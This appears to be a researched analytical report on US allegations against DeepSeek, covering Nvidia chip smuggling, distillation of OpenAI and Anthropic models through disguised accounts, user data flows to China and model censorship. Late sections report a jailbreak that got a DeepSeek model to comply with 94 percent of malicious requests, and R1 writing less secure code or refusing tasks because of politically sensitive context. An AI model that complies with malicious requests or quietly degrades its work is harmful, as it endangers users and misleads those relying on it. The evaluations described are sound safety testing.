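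In February 2026 another anonymous official, a senior member of the Trump administration, made a stronger allegation. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports the official's claim that DeepSeek had trained a model it was about to release on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced generation, and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Nvidia has never had permission to ship Blackwells to China, so an earlier lawful purchase could not explain their presence there.

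The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American hardware. If DeepSeek did so, the absence of those signs in the released model would not be evidence against the allegation, which makes the allegation hard for outsiders to test. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

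Other smuggling cases make the story plausible. In a letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators described an alleged scheme to sell servers to customers in China, some containing B200s, which are Blackwell chips. That suggests Blackwells could reach China, but it does not show that DeepSeek bought any. Even if the official was right, the allegation is about a 2026 model, so it would not show that DeepSeek used illegal chips for V3 or R1, and the House committee could not have relied on it in April 2025.

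### Nvidia's technical help

The committee eventually got documents from Nvidia. Moolenaar used them in a January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to describe how Nvidia had worked with DeepSeek. Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s, he wrote, and the company boasted in internal records of how few GPU-hours V3 needed. Nvidia also proposed to offer DeepSeek's model as a NIM, a preconfigured package that businesses can easily run on Nvidia's chips. Its staff described using R1 to write some of the low-level code that runs on those chips. Nvidia's stated reasons for the relationship were to promote the "ecosystem flywheel" and improve its own products.

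Moolenaar did not claim that any of this was illegal. He conceded that DeepSeek had looked like a genuine civilian lab at the time. It was not on any US blacklist, and nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor. He wrote that Nvidia treated it as a "legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". He complained that DeepSeek's models later appeared in Chinese military institutions, including hospitals and mobilisation offices, and that Nvidia had been unable to foresee this.

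The letter does little to support the claim that DeepSeek evaded export controls. Moolenaar quoted no sales records, although the committee had asked for them nine months earlier. In describing Nvidia's help, he assumes that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, as both companies say. If DeepSeek could get so much out of a chip that complied with the controls, that suggests the controls were too loose rather than that DeepSeek broke them.

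### What happened to the chip recommendations

The H20 restrictions the committee wanted lasted about three months. By July 2025 the administration was preparing to let Nvidia resume sales. Moolenaar objected in a letter, which the House Select Committee on China announced in *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). He argued that the H20 was much better than anything Chinese firms could mass-produce, especially in its memory, which matters for running a model once it is trained. The announcement also cites the committee's April report for the claim that H20s were "instrumental" in enabling R1, but the report contains no such finding. It lists 30,000 H20s in DeepSeek's fleet without specifying what DeepSeek used them for, and DeepSeek says it trained R1 on H800s.

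Policy then moved further from the committee's requests. In August President Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell a scaled-down version of its Blackwell chip in China, though he later changed his mind. In December he decided to allow sales of the H200, which was then Nvidia's second most advanced chip and far more powerful than the H20. That month Moolenaar's committee wrote to Lutnick again, citing new reports that DeepSeek was "now forced to rely on smuggled" Nvidia chips (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

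Supporters and opponents of the sales drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling chips to China would give Huawei and other Chinese companies less reason to catch up. Saif Khan, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that if Chinese companies depended on smuggled Blackwells, they must be badly short of chips, and H200s would be "a lifeline".

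The Commerce Department's H200 rule, issued in January 2026, requires exporters to certify that the chips will not serve military users and forbids buyers to give such users remote access. In his letter that month, Moolenaar asked for strict enforcement, even if this stopped all H200 exports to China. Shipments had not begun in late February because of disputes over these conditions.

The committee has had more success with enforcement. It had asked for more prosecutions, and the 17 smuggling defendants and the blacklisting of Megaspeed fit that request, though Commerce began investigating Megaspeed before the committee published its report. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a bill to make chipmakers build location tracking into their high-end chips, as the committee had suggested. Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* notes that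 Nvidia opposes such a requirement but has developed its own tracking software. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole in the controls on AI chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal over Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

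That scandal brought Jensen Huang before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were taking Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. His admission makes smuggling harder to dismiss as a general explanation for how Chinese companies get chips, but does not identify DeepSeek as a buyer.

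Remote access, which the House committee had wanted to restrict in 2025, was still a concern at the Senate hearing. Tim Scott, the chairman, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the senators have also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

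## Copying US models, sending data to China and censoring answers

Only the copying allegation is relevant to what DeepSeek's models cost. A developer that trains on a rival's outputs can skip research that the rival had to pay for, and that saving doesn't appear in a count of GPU-hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and three US security agencies have accused DeepSeek of this, and their accounts make it likely that its staff extracted material from American models. It is unknown how much of that material went into V3 and the original R1, because most of the detailed accusations concern later models.

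### How distillation works

A developer sends questions to a strong model, the "teacher", keeps the good answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. This requires only the teacher's text, so anyone with an account can try it. A Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model.

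AI companies routinely use their own models' outputs to train other models. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, and Guo and colleagues report that these outperformed the versions tuned by the smaller models' original developers.

A teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning, or sort good training data from bad, without supplying answers to imitate. Either way, the student's developer still needs chips. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, according to AsiaOne, but it lets a developer pay once for an expensive answer and use it many times.

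### What OpenAI told the committee

OpenAI's letter to the committee accused DeepSeek employees of using its models in all these ways. The extracted reasoning would have been especially valuable because OpenAI showed o1 users only a summary of it.

OpenAI worded its letter more carefully than the committee worded its summary. It wrote that the extracted outputs "can be used" for distillation, but did not quite allege that DeepSeek trained R1 on them. The only evidence it cited from R1 itself was that some "reasoning structures and phrase patterns" resemble those of OpenAI's models. That is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and any model trained on it may pick up the style.

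Account records would be much better evidence because they could show who sent which questions and when, though not what DeepSeek did with the answers. Neither OpenAI nor the House Select Committee on China published any such records. The committee also gave no source for its statement that DeepSeek personnel used aliases and bought dozens of accounts.

OpenAI's claims, even if all true, would not prove that the copying was "unlawful", as the committee's summary calls it. A customer who violates OpenAI's terms of use breaches a contract. Using false identities might also break fraud laws, but the committee cites no statute or court ruling. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators only that some of these activities could amount to intellectual property theft, according to AsiaOne.

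### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek answered the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1 and its exchanges with the referees. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 to copy reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

In the paper's supplement, Guo and colleagues write that to train V3-Base, the pre-trained model from which DeepSeek built both V3 and R1, they "exclusively use plain web pages and e-books, without incorporating any synthetic data". They concede that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned "indirectly". They add that they "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI in the cooldown, the last phase of pre-training, for which developers usually choose their best data.

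The best support for DeepSeek's denial is R1-Zero, the preliminary model, which learned to reason without examples to imitate. Its score on problems from a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggest it did not need them.

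DeepSeek then used R1-Zero to write the first training examples for R1, discarded those with wrong answers and used V3 to tidy up the rest. People checked the results. An intermediate version of R1 wrote most of the later examples, about 600,000, and V3 judged some of the answers. By this account, DeepSeek used its own models to write and grade the examples, whereas OpenAI says that DeepSeek employees used OpenAI's models as graders. The two accounts may describe different projects. If they describe the same one, either DeepSeek left something out or OpenAI misread its records.

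The reply's statement about web pages and e-books covers V3-Base, but not the examples that DeepSeek used to turn that model into a chatbot, some of which it reused for R1. In its technical report on V3, the company says the examples that don't involve reasoning came from an earlier DeepSeek model, but doesn't say where that model's data came from. DeepSeek also says it buys proprietary datasets from outside suppliers, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. A supplier could have used American models to produce them.

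### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI sent the committee a second memo on 12 February 2026 and made this one public, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). The Taipei Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's account. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the requests' origin, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The memo is mainly about how DeepSeek was training R1's successor, but Moolenaar responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

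Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its model Claude to DeepSeek and said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers there. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce training data for a reasoning model. Others used Claude as a grader. This resembles what OpenAI described a year earlier and makes OpenAI's claim more believable.

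DeepSeek's share of the activity was small. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges in total, more than 13 million of them from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Anthropic did not say when DeepSeek's exchanges took place or which model they were for, so they can't be tied to V3 or R1. The only rules Anthropic named were its own terms of service and regional restrictions, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the company had accused the Chinese laboratories of violating "corporate law".

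In April the US State Department told its diplomats to raise DeepSeek's alleged copying of American models with other governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek and five other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

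This is the most direct official accusation about V3 and R1, because the agencies name both models. Unlike the committee, they also criticize the cost figure, calling the $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but most of the twelve did not exist when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September, which is too late even for the agencies' own period. DeepSeek kept updating V3 and R1 during 2025, so the list may well be accurate for the updates. But few of the listed models besides GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available to train the versions whose cost is in dispute. The agencies published no records either, though they presumably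 have access to intelligence that outsiders can't see.

Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. At the July meeting with the Commerce Department, they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, according to AsiaOne. Later that month, China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Distillation is common, so the defence has some force, but it doesn't address the complaint about disguised accounts and broken terms of service.

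### What copying would do to the cost

Training on text copied from US models would not change the number of GPU-hours in V3's final run. A chip takes as long to process a sentence from ChatGPT as one of the same length from a novel, so the run would still cost $5.576 million at the hourly GPU price DeepSeek used.

Extracted outputs could not have made up much of V3's pre-training data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, while the NSA, CISA and FBI refer to billions of extracted tokens for all six companies over almost two years. Even 100 billion would be less than 1 percent of V3's pre-training data. Distilled material is more useful in post-training, where a few good examples can greatly change a model's behaviour, but post-training accounts for only $10,000 of the stated $5.576 million training cost.

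The outputs would also have cost little. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. If OpenAI's o1 had written all of them, contrary to DeepSeek's account, they would have cost about $260,000 at o1's list price of $60 per million tokens. That is less than 5 percent of the published training cost of V3.

The main saving would be in research. OpenAI had to discover how to train a reasoning model and pay for the failed attempts. A company that can study the results, or have a rival's model grade its work, needs fewer experiments and human experts. Nobody has estimated what this was worth to DeepSeek. The NSA, CISA and FBI mention a "true cost" but give no amount.

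So the agencies have a point about how people use the $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments, but not that it might also exclude help from other companies' models. If DeepSeek had such help, an independent developer would need to spend more than DeepSeek did to reach the same result. The same is true to a lesser degree if V3 learned from OpenAI's answers only through the open web, as DeepSeek admits it may have.

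Observers also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason their models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data (AsiaOne).

### Where users' data goes

DeepSeek's privacy policy says that the company stores users' data in China. The data includes chat histories, device details and the rhythm of a person's typing. The House Select Committee on China could cite this policy as evidence that users' data goes to China. The committee is also right that Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the state.

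The connection to China Mobile is less certain. Feroot, a security firm, found code in DeepSeek's web login page that links to the state-owned operator. According to the Associated Press story that the committee cites, researchers saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, though they couldn't rule it out for other users. The committee included a caveat about the extent of transmission, but immediately afterward wrote that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks controlled by the Chinese government, a claim that the link in the login page doesn't establish.

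South Korea's data protection authority produced firmer evidence eight days after the committee's report. It found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud business owned by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it did this to improve security and the app's interface, and that it had stopped on 10 April. The committee had warned about ByteDance's tracking tools in the app, and that warning was more accurate than its claim about China Mobile.

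China's foreign ministry responded that the government has never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never will. This doesn't address the committee's main worry that the state could demand the data legally. No one has publicly shown that it has demanded data on DeepSeek's American users.

### Censorship, in the app and in the model

The 85 percent figure comes from a test by Promptfoo, which wrote 1,360 prompts about subjects that are sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Cultural Revolution. R1 responded to 1,156 of them with a refusal or a canned official answer. Promptfoo chose the prompts to provoke censorship, so the result doesn't measure how often DeepSeek censors ordinary conversations.

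DeepSeek's app has a filter that can erase an answer before the user sees it, and the model itself has learned to avoid or slant certain subjects. Anyone who downloads the model's published weights (its parameters) and runs them on another computer avoids the filter and sends no data to DeepSeek, but the model still avoids or slants those subjects. Anthropic may have seen DeepSeek preparing some of this training when DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to use as training data.

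In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. It found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. When the center used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American AI, but the comparison is much more informative than a refusal rate for one model.

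In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when prompts included certain politically sensitive details, even though these were irrelevant to the task. Its researchers tested the downloaded model, without the app's filter, on 50 programming tasks. R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time, but the rate rose to 27.2 percent when the researchers added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also refused about 45 percent of requests for software for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike did not think that DeepSeek had designed the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the flaws were a side effect of training R1 to follow the party line.

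### The ban on federal purchases

The committee sought to address these risks by keeping Chinese models out of the federal government. In June 2025 Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would require a federal council to list AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies could not buy or use listed AI without an exemption, such as one for research. Congress has not passed the bill.

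The US government has restricted DeepSeek more than Chinese AI in general. The defence policy act of December 2025 required the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems, and the 2026 Homeland Security order extended the removal of DeepSeek's technology to civilian agencies.
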